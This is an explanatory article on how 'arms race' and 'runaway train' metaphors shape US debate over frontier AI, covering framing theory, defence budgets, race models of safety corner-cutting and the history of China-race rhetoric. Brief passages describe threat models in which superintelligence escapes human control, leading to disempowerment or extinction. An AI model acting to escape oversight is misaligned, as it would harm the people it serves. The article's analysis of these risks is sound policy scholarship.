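# "Arms race" and "runaway train": how political metaphors frame the risks of frontier AI

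## What framing is, and who takes part in this debate

Politicians, companies and commentators in the United States often describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as either a race, usually against China, that America has to win, or a runaway machine, typically a train, that somebody has to brake before it crashes. Race language took hold after 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, an online publication on AI policy. In 2025 the White House included the words "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. The two images support nearly opposite policies, and each implies factual claims that a listener can accept without noticing. Research on framing and metaphor helps identify those claims.

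### Frames and metaphors

*Framing* (Entman, 1993), an article in the *Journal of Communication*, gives a much-used definition of a frame. A writer or speaker frames a subject by selecting some parts of it and making them "more salient", meaning easier to notice and remember, which promotes a particular view. A frame can do up to four things: define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American news during the cold war did all four when it covered distant civil wars. It presented the war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their conduct as atheistic aggression, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

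One sentence can serve several of these functions. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, told the public that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the line as typical of its kind. In Entman's terms, the problem is a Chinese victory, the cause would be European-style rules, and the remedy is to leave developers alone. Cruz did not state the judgement that a Chinese victory would be bad, presumably because most of his listeners already agreed.

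A frame's omissions matter as much as what it includes. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. The two camps disagreed, but negotiation was outside the frame, so its advocates got little coverage and won few supporters. In a similar dispute over AI, Anthropic, an AI company, wants tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia calls such limits "misguided". Each presents its policy as the way for America to stay ahead, so they can argue for years without asking whether America should be racing.

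To show how much wording can matter, Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 people certainly dying or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, only 22% took the certain option. The result is striking because the two versions are arithmetically identical, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to politics, where rival frames usually disagree about the facts too. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. Showing that "race" and "train" influence people requires experiments on the metaphors themselves.

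A conceptual metaphor is narrower than a frame. Lakoff and Johnson (2003), in *Metaphors we live by*, first published in 1980, describe it as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". Their opening example is argument as war. English speakers attack a position, defend a claim, and win or lose. These expressions all come from the same underlying comparison, which also affects what people do when they argue. The comparison hides some aspects of arguing too, so someone in a heated argument easily forgets that the other person is giving up time in an effort to be understood.

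Every metaphor fits its subject only partly. People "spend" time, for example, but they can't get it refunded. Pointing out a mismatch is therefore a weak objection unless a policy depends on the part that doesn't fit. The AI Action Plan likens the contest with China to the space race. Arbel and Tokson reply that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon and that AI has no such endpoint. If they are right, the mismatch matters, because a promise to win assumes that the contest ends.

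*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs concepts* (2019) argues that a metaphor can perform one or more of Entman's four functions of framing by highlighting some similarities between two things and hiding others.

### One release, described twice

Suppose a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models, releases a new one. The new model writes better software than the previous one and works longer without help.

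In the race framing, the American lab has just made rapid progress, and its Chinese rivals are some months behind but catching up. A law requiring three more months of testing would give them the lead, so the obvious response seems to be to remove rules that slow the lab down.

The runaway train metaphor presents the same release as another jump in speed. The passengers never agreed to it, the engineers admit that they don't fully understand the controls, and no one knows how far ahead the next bend is. Described this way, the obvious response is to find the brake.

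| | A lap in a race | A train gaining speed |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A rival may take the lead | Speed is outrunning control |
| Cause | Chinese progress, and rules that slow American labs | Companies that keep adding power, and no one with authority to stop them |
| Judgement | Falling behind would betray the free world | Carrying unwilling passengers at this speed is reckless |
| What looks sensible | More chips and power stations, fewer state laws, faster military use, limits on exports to China | Safety tests before release, legal power to halt training, a pause, an agreement with other countries |
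| What drops out of sight | Whether the model is safe, and everyone who is not running | Other developers who would carry on, and the benefits of arriving |

Both versions can describe the model without saying anything false. They differ in what they add to that description. The arms race adds a rival close behind, and the runaway train adds a bend ahead. Speakers also mix the images. Arbel and Tokson call building superintelligence before anyone can make it safe "a race toward a brick wall", which keeps the idea of a race but ends it in a crash.

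### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Much of the debate is about systems that the frontier labs are trying to build. The best-known labs are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for it. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", according to Transformer, and suggests a technology useful in many industries more than one that matches the human mind. An American and a Chinese executive who both say they are pursuing AGI may therefore mean different things.

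Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) goes further and includes the possibility of a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, with less and less human work. Today the supply of skilled researchers limits how fast a lab can move. Once AI did most of the research, that limit would no longer apply, and each improved system would speed up work on the next. A lab with a small lead might then pull further ahead every month. Its lead could eventually become what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. In the race metaphor, recursive self-improvement could make a narrow win permanent, while in the train metaphor it is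 the point at which people can no longer reach the brake.

Arbel and Tokson doubt the first of these conclusions. They argue that returns to AI research have so far been log-linear, so each further step of the same size takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. Limits on chips and electricity would then hold the leader back while others entered the same cycle. Their objection concerns how steeply progress would climb once AI does AI research, not whether AI can do it.

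Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Believers in the dominance doctrine think that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Believers in the extinction doctrine think that people will lose control of superintelligence, which will likely lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation. The first two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether its makers will be able to control it. A race for superintelligence makes sense only if the winner can control it, so technical research on control bears directly on a dispute that is usually presented as a matter of foreign policy.

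### The parties

The Trump administration is the most powerful user of race framing. Its Action Plan opens by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance", and Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." But not all of its officials have superintelligence in mind. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", said that winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Sacks is describing a contest for market share, which someone can want to win while holding a view close to the replacement doctrine.

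Party is a poor guide to how members of Congress talk about AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has sounded much like Cruz, warning that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Sceptics of the industry also come from both parties. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led a series of Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that even at those hearings, industry witnesses tied unfettered AI development to American values, and a number of senators took up the theme. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent whose speeches urge a slowdown, appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 and called for international cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered that the real threat to AI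 safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

The labs' words and actions support both metaphors. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei argues on this basis for tighter chip controls. OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data. Yet Anthropic exists because researchers at OpenAI were alarmed by how fast their employer was moving.

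Investors have a financial stake in the outcome. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians that a bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay in 2024 on the need to beat China to AGI, then started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Such a stake is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false or that the person making it is insincere.

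Safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI under human control and prevent catastrophic misuse. Many of them want to slow down, but people in the field also helped build the case for racing. *WIRED* credited Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and others with laying the groundwork for the Biden administration's chip export controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organisations behind that approach. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses the connection.

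China specialists mostly dispute the description of the rival, China. They include Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, Samm Sacks of New America (not to be confused with David Sacks), Graham Webster of Stanford and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* illustrates their position. It argues that Chinese developers compete hard, but in other areas, which Kyle Chan of Brookings lists as efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products.

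A last group thinks that both images make too much of AI. Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" lumps together separate, purpose-built systems and creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of existential risk draws attention and regulation away from people already harmed by automated weapons and workplace surveillance. Holland Michel (2023), in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, argued that assumptions such as the idea of a race serve "a narrow but powerful set of interests", and that AI could imitate only narrow facets of human intelligence. Progress since 2023 has badly weakened the second argument, but the first does not depend on how capable AI is.

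### Competition, talk and policy

People use the phrase "AI race" for competition itself, for talk about competition, and for the policies they use that talk to justify. Labs and governments do compete. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. People then describe such events as a contest to be won. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". People also use this kind of talk to argue for policies. When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, one lobbyist invoked the race with China and added that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down".

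Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) already treated the dangers of a race narrative separately from those of an actual race. *Against racing to AGI* goes further, arguing that the rhetoric has moved towards a race to AGI but the race itself has not begun. The step from talk to policy also needs its own justification. Chatham House (2023) allowed that "race" may be a harmless turn of phrase in a strategy document, but said it can cause trouble once governments write binding rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and firms use national-security rhetoric strategically to hold off regulation. A person could accept that R1 was a serious competitive achievement without seeing it as a reason to stop Colorado or California from passing a law.

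The three also affect one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold. Contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection similarly say the arms-race image is powerful because it can fulfil itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Because this claim is about decisions in Beijing, it needs evidence from China, some of which is anecdotal. Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when the Action Plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

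## What an arms race is, and how far AI competition fits

Judging whether an AI arms race has begun requires a definition of the term. Scholars of international relations faced the same problem with earlier build-ups, such as the naval contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War, and many of them use the term more narrowly than politicians do.

### The spending test

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies Michael D. Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race to AI. Wallace defined an arms race as a situation in which rivalry between two or more countries, rather than domestic politics, makes their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. The countries must also be roughly comparable in strength, with foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. He put the historical norm for growth in military budgets at 4 to 5% a year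 after inflation, and growth during arms races at more than 10%, sometimes 20 to 25%. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but they commonly require a sudden jump in spending or forces.

A country can therefore buy new technology with a rival in mind without being in an arms race. Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and comparable strength but did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon put about $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget. Scharre conceded that any such figure is crude, because nobody can count AI systems the way navies count ships, but he still concluded that there was no AI arms race.

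The sums have changed a good deal since then. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which is 42% more than the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and related logistics. A year earlier the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, as DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reported. The two categories don't match exactly, but the amount roughly quadrupled. (A more startling figure, a rise of over 24,000%, refers to a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Pentagon only created it in 2025, so almost any serious budget would have been an enormous increase.)

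This request appears to pass Wallace's threshold several times over, but Congress may not fund it. Nearly all of the autonomy money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, and Breaking Defense (2026) called that a bet. By July leading Republican appropriators had lost enthusiasm for the idea, according to Lackey (2026) in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. Lackey's company sells planning software to the military and would like Congress to find the money. Without reconciliation, the total request falls to $1.15 trillion, about 9% above this year's total and just under Wallace's threshold even before inflation. Pentagon officials, however, put the growth in general funding at 22.6%, presumably because they start from a different baseline. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill,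 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee called its own recommendation the largest annual investment of its kind in American history in real terms, but also noted that it was only 3.22% of GDP, well below the cold war average.

Under Wallace's definition, the reason for the rise in spending also matters. In October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, defended the request by citing a near-equal adversary whose military build-up may have no precedent, and warned that whoever is behind in autonomy and AI now will fall further behind, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *这次，美防长没点名中国* ("This time, the US defence secretary didn't name China", 2026). Hegseth was justifying the spending by rivalry. But when Lieutenant General Steven Whitney explained the drone money to reporters in April, he gave the example of Ukraine, where drones fight drones. An army that had watched that war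 would probably want more drones even without a rivalry with China. American budgets alone also can't establish that there is a true arms race, because that requires a second country whose spending surges at the same time and for the same reason.

Military AI now looks more like an arms race than it did when Scharre wrote, though the case is still unproven. The autonomy request would be about 3.6% of the total, and part of it would pay for airframes and logistics that have little to do with AI. Rodriguez, summarising a later podcast interview with Scharre, gives AI's share of the defence budget as roughly 1%. Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever military learns to use the technology well. Geist (2016) had taken the opposite view, writing of an AI arms race that researchers should help to manage and warning that some of the riskiest military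 uses of AI do not involve selecting targets.

### Three contests with one name

Scholars and journalists use "AI arms race" for economic competition, automated cyberwarfare and putting AI into weapons. Peter Asaro calls some of these meanings incompatible, and doubts that any single policy could deal with all of them. He wrote *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019) and previewed its argument in *Why the world needs to regulate autonomous weapons, and soon*.

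In the American debate, people use "arms race" for at least three contests. Armed forces adopt AI for weapons, intelligence and planning. Governments may seek AGI because they believe it would bring lasting dominance. Companies compete for customers.

| Criterion | Military AI | States seeking AGI | Companies seeking market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal growth in military spending | Requested in the United States for 2027 | Hard to see, since private firms make most AI investment | No, the money is private |
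| Growth driven by the rivalry | Partly, alongside lessons from Ukraine | Yes, where a government thinks first place would be decisive | Yes, but the rivalry is over sales |
| Comparable rivals whose policies depend on each other | Arguably the United States and China | The same two, if China is seeking AGI at all | Many firms, often in the same country |
| The product is a weapon | Often | It could become one | Mostly not |

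The middle contest fails Wallace's test largely because the test measures military budgets, and a government could stake its future on AGI by helping private labs get chips and electricity while its defence budget hardly moved. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and each may think it would win a war. The paper identifies three dangers in this contest: a rival may overtake, the competition may trigger a war, or people may lose control of the AI itself. The first two are familiar from older arms races, so a contest can fail Wallace's test and still be dangerous in some of the same ways.

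Competition for market share is the kind of AI competition least like an arms race. If one company wins a customer from another, the loser has less revenue but is no less safe, and the customer probably has a better product. David Sacks's version of winning, in which the world runs on American technology, is mostly about market share. Calling that an arms race implies that national survival is at stake without arguing that it is.

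Many scholars prefer the term "technology race". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The review found general agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge gives electricity and telecommunications as earlier examples of such technologies. The spread of electricity is not usually described as an arms race, although armies used it too. Hatz also notes agreement that a technology race can contain an arms race in military applications. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) similarly describes several overlapping competitions in areas such as nuclear deterrence, cyberwarfare and air warfare.

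In Germany, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) propose a more detailed alternative, the "geopolitical innovation race". *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* summarises their longer article, *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, for which they analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They distinguish an innovation race from an arms race in four ways. The payoffs are uncertain, so all sides can gain from cooperation as well as lose from conflict. The competitors are networks of firms, universities and ministries rather than states acting as single units. Governments want growth and status as well as security. They also leave the meaning of AI open. One Chinese document mentions weapons like "killer bees", but all three governments mostly present AI as a key technology for national prosperity.

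These distinctions are useful, though strategy papers show how governments wish to appear. Schmid and colleagues also mostly cite documents from 2017 to 2021, before the recent surge in military requests, and they acknowledge that the US government and industry have drawn closer since 2025. Their term probably describes AI competition as a whole better than "arms race" does, but it may fit the military part less well than it did five years ago.

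Someone who calls AI competition a "technology race" rather than an arms race can still think that falling behind would be a disaster. Scharre expects AI to affect national power mostly through the civilian economy, and gives the industrial revolution as a precedent. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land.

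### The security dilemma

Scharre prefers to describe the military contest as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer lead others to feel less safe and respond in kind. The idea is broader than an arms race because it requires no particular rate of spending. Robert Jervis gave the standard account in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival less secure isn't obviously bad, since a less secure rival may be easier to deter. The harm comes from the rival's response. If the rival arms too, both states may end up with the old balance of power and less money, or with a worse kind of war. In the First World War, fear of French work on poison gas helped push Germany towards chemical weapons, which increased suffering on both sides without giving either a great advantage.

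Scharre's main worry about AI is speed. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, asked in 2016 what the United States would do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster, "even if they're bad". A commander who keeps people in the loop might lose to one who doesn't, so both sides remove them and neither gains an advantage. Automated trading has already produced something similar in financial markets, where prices can collapse within moments in a "flash crash". Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading, but opposing armies have no regulator to impose a halt. Scharre allows that this contest is an arms race in the biological sense, as when predators and prey both grow faster over generations and neither pulls ahead.

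Speed also matters before a system reaches the battlefield. A military that fears a rival may skip tests to field a system sooner, and if the rival does the same, the two are in a race to the bottom on safety. They only have to believe they are in a race for this to happen, which is why Scharre advises governments to stop claiming that there is one.

The best example of skipped testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Engineers had planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure, and the same condition later caused a crash that killed 19. The case shows that militaries will cut tests to save time, but it is weaker evidence that rivalry drives them to do so. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign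 competitor, and ending a race would not remove that kind of pressure.

### How a race can erode safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition could lead AI developers to cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

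Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI first, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap, *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can do one of two things:

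- It can stand back. The leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team.
- It can undercut the leader. To make up the gap it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its expected payoff is just below *s* − *d*.

Standing back is at least as good as overtaking when *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *d*/*e* without tempting the second team to overtake, but any more caution would risk losing. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, writing the gap as Δ.

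If the gap is 0.3 and enmity (*e*) is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If *e* is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero. The technology and the winner are the same in each case, and the leader gives up safety only to keep the lead it already has.

The danger also grows as the gap in capability between teams narrows, and the gap tends to be smaller when more teams compete. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

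Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising finding concerns information. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. They also vary μ, the top of the range of possible capabilities. When μ is high, skill matters more than corner-cutting. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Skill matters a lot, enmity is full (μ = 2, *e* = 1) | Skill matters little, enmity is moderate (μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) |
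|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. The order of the other conditions varies. When there is little enmity between teams and little reward for skill, it can be safer for teams to know each other's strength than for each to know only its own.

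Armstrong and colleagues themselves caution that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, so it would be rash to conclude that labs should hide their progress. Some of the nuclear historians in Hatz's review are more doubtful about secrecy. Toby Ord points to the Soviet spies who got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and expects key ideas about AI to leak similarly.

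The model doesn't include political rhetoric, but one can infer that hostile rhetoric would act through *e* and through beliefs about the gap, *d*. When JD Vance warns that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, he is in effect arguing for a high value of *e*. Rhetoric could also mislead a leader about *d*. With *e* = 0.5 and a true gap of 0.3, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6. If commentators persuaded the leader that the gap was only 0.1, it would choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster would double from 40% to 80%. This example extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues, who assume that teams with public information are right about the gap. Hostile rhetoric may still be accurate: if a rival's victory really would be terrible, *e* should be high, and the danger comes from the facts as much as from how people describe them.

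### When racing is the losing move

People who say that AI labs are trapped in a race usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both held back. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, disputed that picture in her 2023 TIME essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. She writes that a party to a classic arms race could always in theory get ahead and win, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be a losing move even for a selfish player.

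Two small tables with invented payoffs show the difference. In each cell the first number is yours and the second is your rival's.

| Racing is the best reply | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 8, 8 | 5, 10 |
| You race | 10, 5 | 7, 7 |

If your rival goes slowly, racing gets you 10 instead of 8. If your rival races, racing gets you 7 instead of 5. So you race. Your rival reasons the same way, and you both get 7 when you could both have had 8 by going slowly.

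Now suppose each party that races adds a separate 50% chance of a catastrophe in which everyone gets 0. The expected payoffs halve if one party races and fall to a quarter if both do.

| Slowing is the best reply | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 8, 8 | 2.5, 5 |
| You race | 5, 2.5 | 1.75, 1.75 |

Going slowly is now better whatever your rival does, even if they are already racing, because speeding up would add more danger than it would win back. Grace compares this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting, reasoning that Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful.

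With these payoffs, if racing adds less than a 20% chance of catastrophe, it is still each side's best choice whatever the other does, as in the first table. If it adds more than about 29%, slowing is always best. Between those figures, the two sides are in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each does best by matching the other. Whether they race then depends on whether they trust each other to go slowly, even if their technology and values stay the same. Talk would matter most in this range because it could change what each side believes about the other.

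In Grace's 2022 survey, nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers who answered put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence. This doesn't settle which game labs are in. Even if racing alone added all of that 10%, it would not be enough to change the game in the tables. But the tables score catastrophe only 5 points below coming second, a strangely small gap if catastrophe means human extinction. If catastrophe scores −100 instead of 0, the added risk needed to change the game drops to about 2%. Much of the argument over racing depends on how much danger speed adds and how bad the worst outcome would be.

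*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) answers the objection that the labs plainly are racing, and say so, by distinguishing behaviour from incentives. Chess champions might play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. That wouldn't make it a chess tournament, and it would be a poor excuse for harming bystanders. The title imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first. None of them knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and the other cities' enthusiasm is no evidence either way.

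This is right, and it undercuts the common inference from "they are racing" to "we must". But it doesn't show that the second table is the correct one. Someone who thinks advanced AI will be easy to control can accept everything Grace says about incentives and still conclude that racing is the better choice. Armstrong and colleagues' model allows for both views, since its leader takes every precaution when enmity is no greater than the gap and fewer precautions when enmity exceeds it.

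Grace's essay in TIME adds two points that a two-by-two table leaves out. First, payoffs to a player can differ from payoffs to society. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the companies' researchers and investors may care a great deal. Second, the best move in a true prisoner's dilemma is to leave the game if possible, and players in the real world can talk, make commitments, check on one another and lobby governments for rules.

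### What the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues describe their model as simplified, and some of the simplifications affect its results. It has a single winner and a single moment of danger, which suits a contest for a decisive strategic advantage. But companies selling AI release one system after another, and everyone can learn from a small accident with one to be more careful with the next. Every team in the model also feels the same enmity towards every other, whereas an American lab might be fairly relaxed about losing to another American lab but horrified at losing to a Chinese one.

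The subtraction *c* − *s* assumes that safety always slows a team down. But Scharre argues that well-tested weapons are more effective, and where that is true, precautions would help a team win. Hatz reports, however, that in a later model by Stafford and colleagues, which combines the security dilemma with features of patent races, investment in safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. In that model, as in the earlier one, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

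The gap is the hardest quantity to estimate. CEPA, a think tank, asks how anyone would measure who is ahead in AI, and the formula's result depends heavily on the answer. With enmity at 0.5, a government that believes its labs lead by 0.5 can tell them to take every precaution. If it looks at the same models and estimates the lead at 0.1, the formula allows the labs a safety level of only 0.2.

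## How the race with China became central to American AI politics

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, how careful the leading team can be depends on the size of its lead and how much the teams fear each other's victory. Since 2017, American politicians and executives have made public claims about the size of the lead and the danger of a rival's victory, nearly always with China as the rival.

### From Facebook's defence to the Pentagon's budget

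In July 2017 China's State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set a goal of AI leadership by 2030. American technology and defence circles took notice immediately, according to Transformer. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the contractor Booz Allen and the Washington think tank CSIS placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest that would matter at least as much as the space race. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. Russia has played little part in the story since, but his remark raised the stakes beyond leadership of an industry.

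Some of the earliest race talk took place in private. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Mark Zuckerberg made a version of the argument publicly in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He warned them of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind competitors with different rules. The hearing was about privacy, but his answer about China moved the subject from Facebook's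 conduct to how new rules might harm the country.

The language became more confrontational that year. The investor Ian Hogarth coined the term "AI nationalism" in an essay, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, and *WIRED* ran an article titled "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All".

Zuckerberg wanted fewer rules, while defence companies raised the same alarm to get more AI into the armed forces. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to militaries, said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that whichever country built new technology into war-fighting fastest would win. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These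 figures evidently use a narrower count than Bloomberg Government's $5 billion for 2020. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, gave the argument official standing. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and many of its members came from industry. The commissioners warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. AI companies stood to gain from most of these measures, though American makers of chipmaking equipment would lose sales under the export controls. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission,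 was one of the people *WIRED* credited with laying the groundwork for Biden's chip controls.

### AGI becomes the finish line

The Biden administration imposed those controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Afterwards, three more specific ideas became popular in Washington: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The case for racing depends on all three. If AGI is decades away, a country that falls behind has time to catch up. If it arrives gradually, a rival a few months behind may stay only a few months behind. And if building it first doesn't bring a decisive advantage, a country can tolerate coming second.

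Axios reporters, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, later wrote that Biden's senior officials worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but were "unusually blunt" in background conversations that every move was meant to keep China from getting there first. Biden raised both concerns in his farewell address, warning that AI "could spawn new threats" without safeguards and insisting that America, not China, must lead its development, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records.

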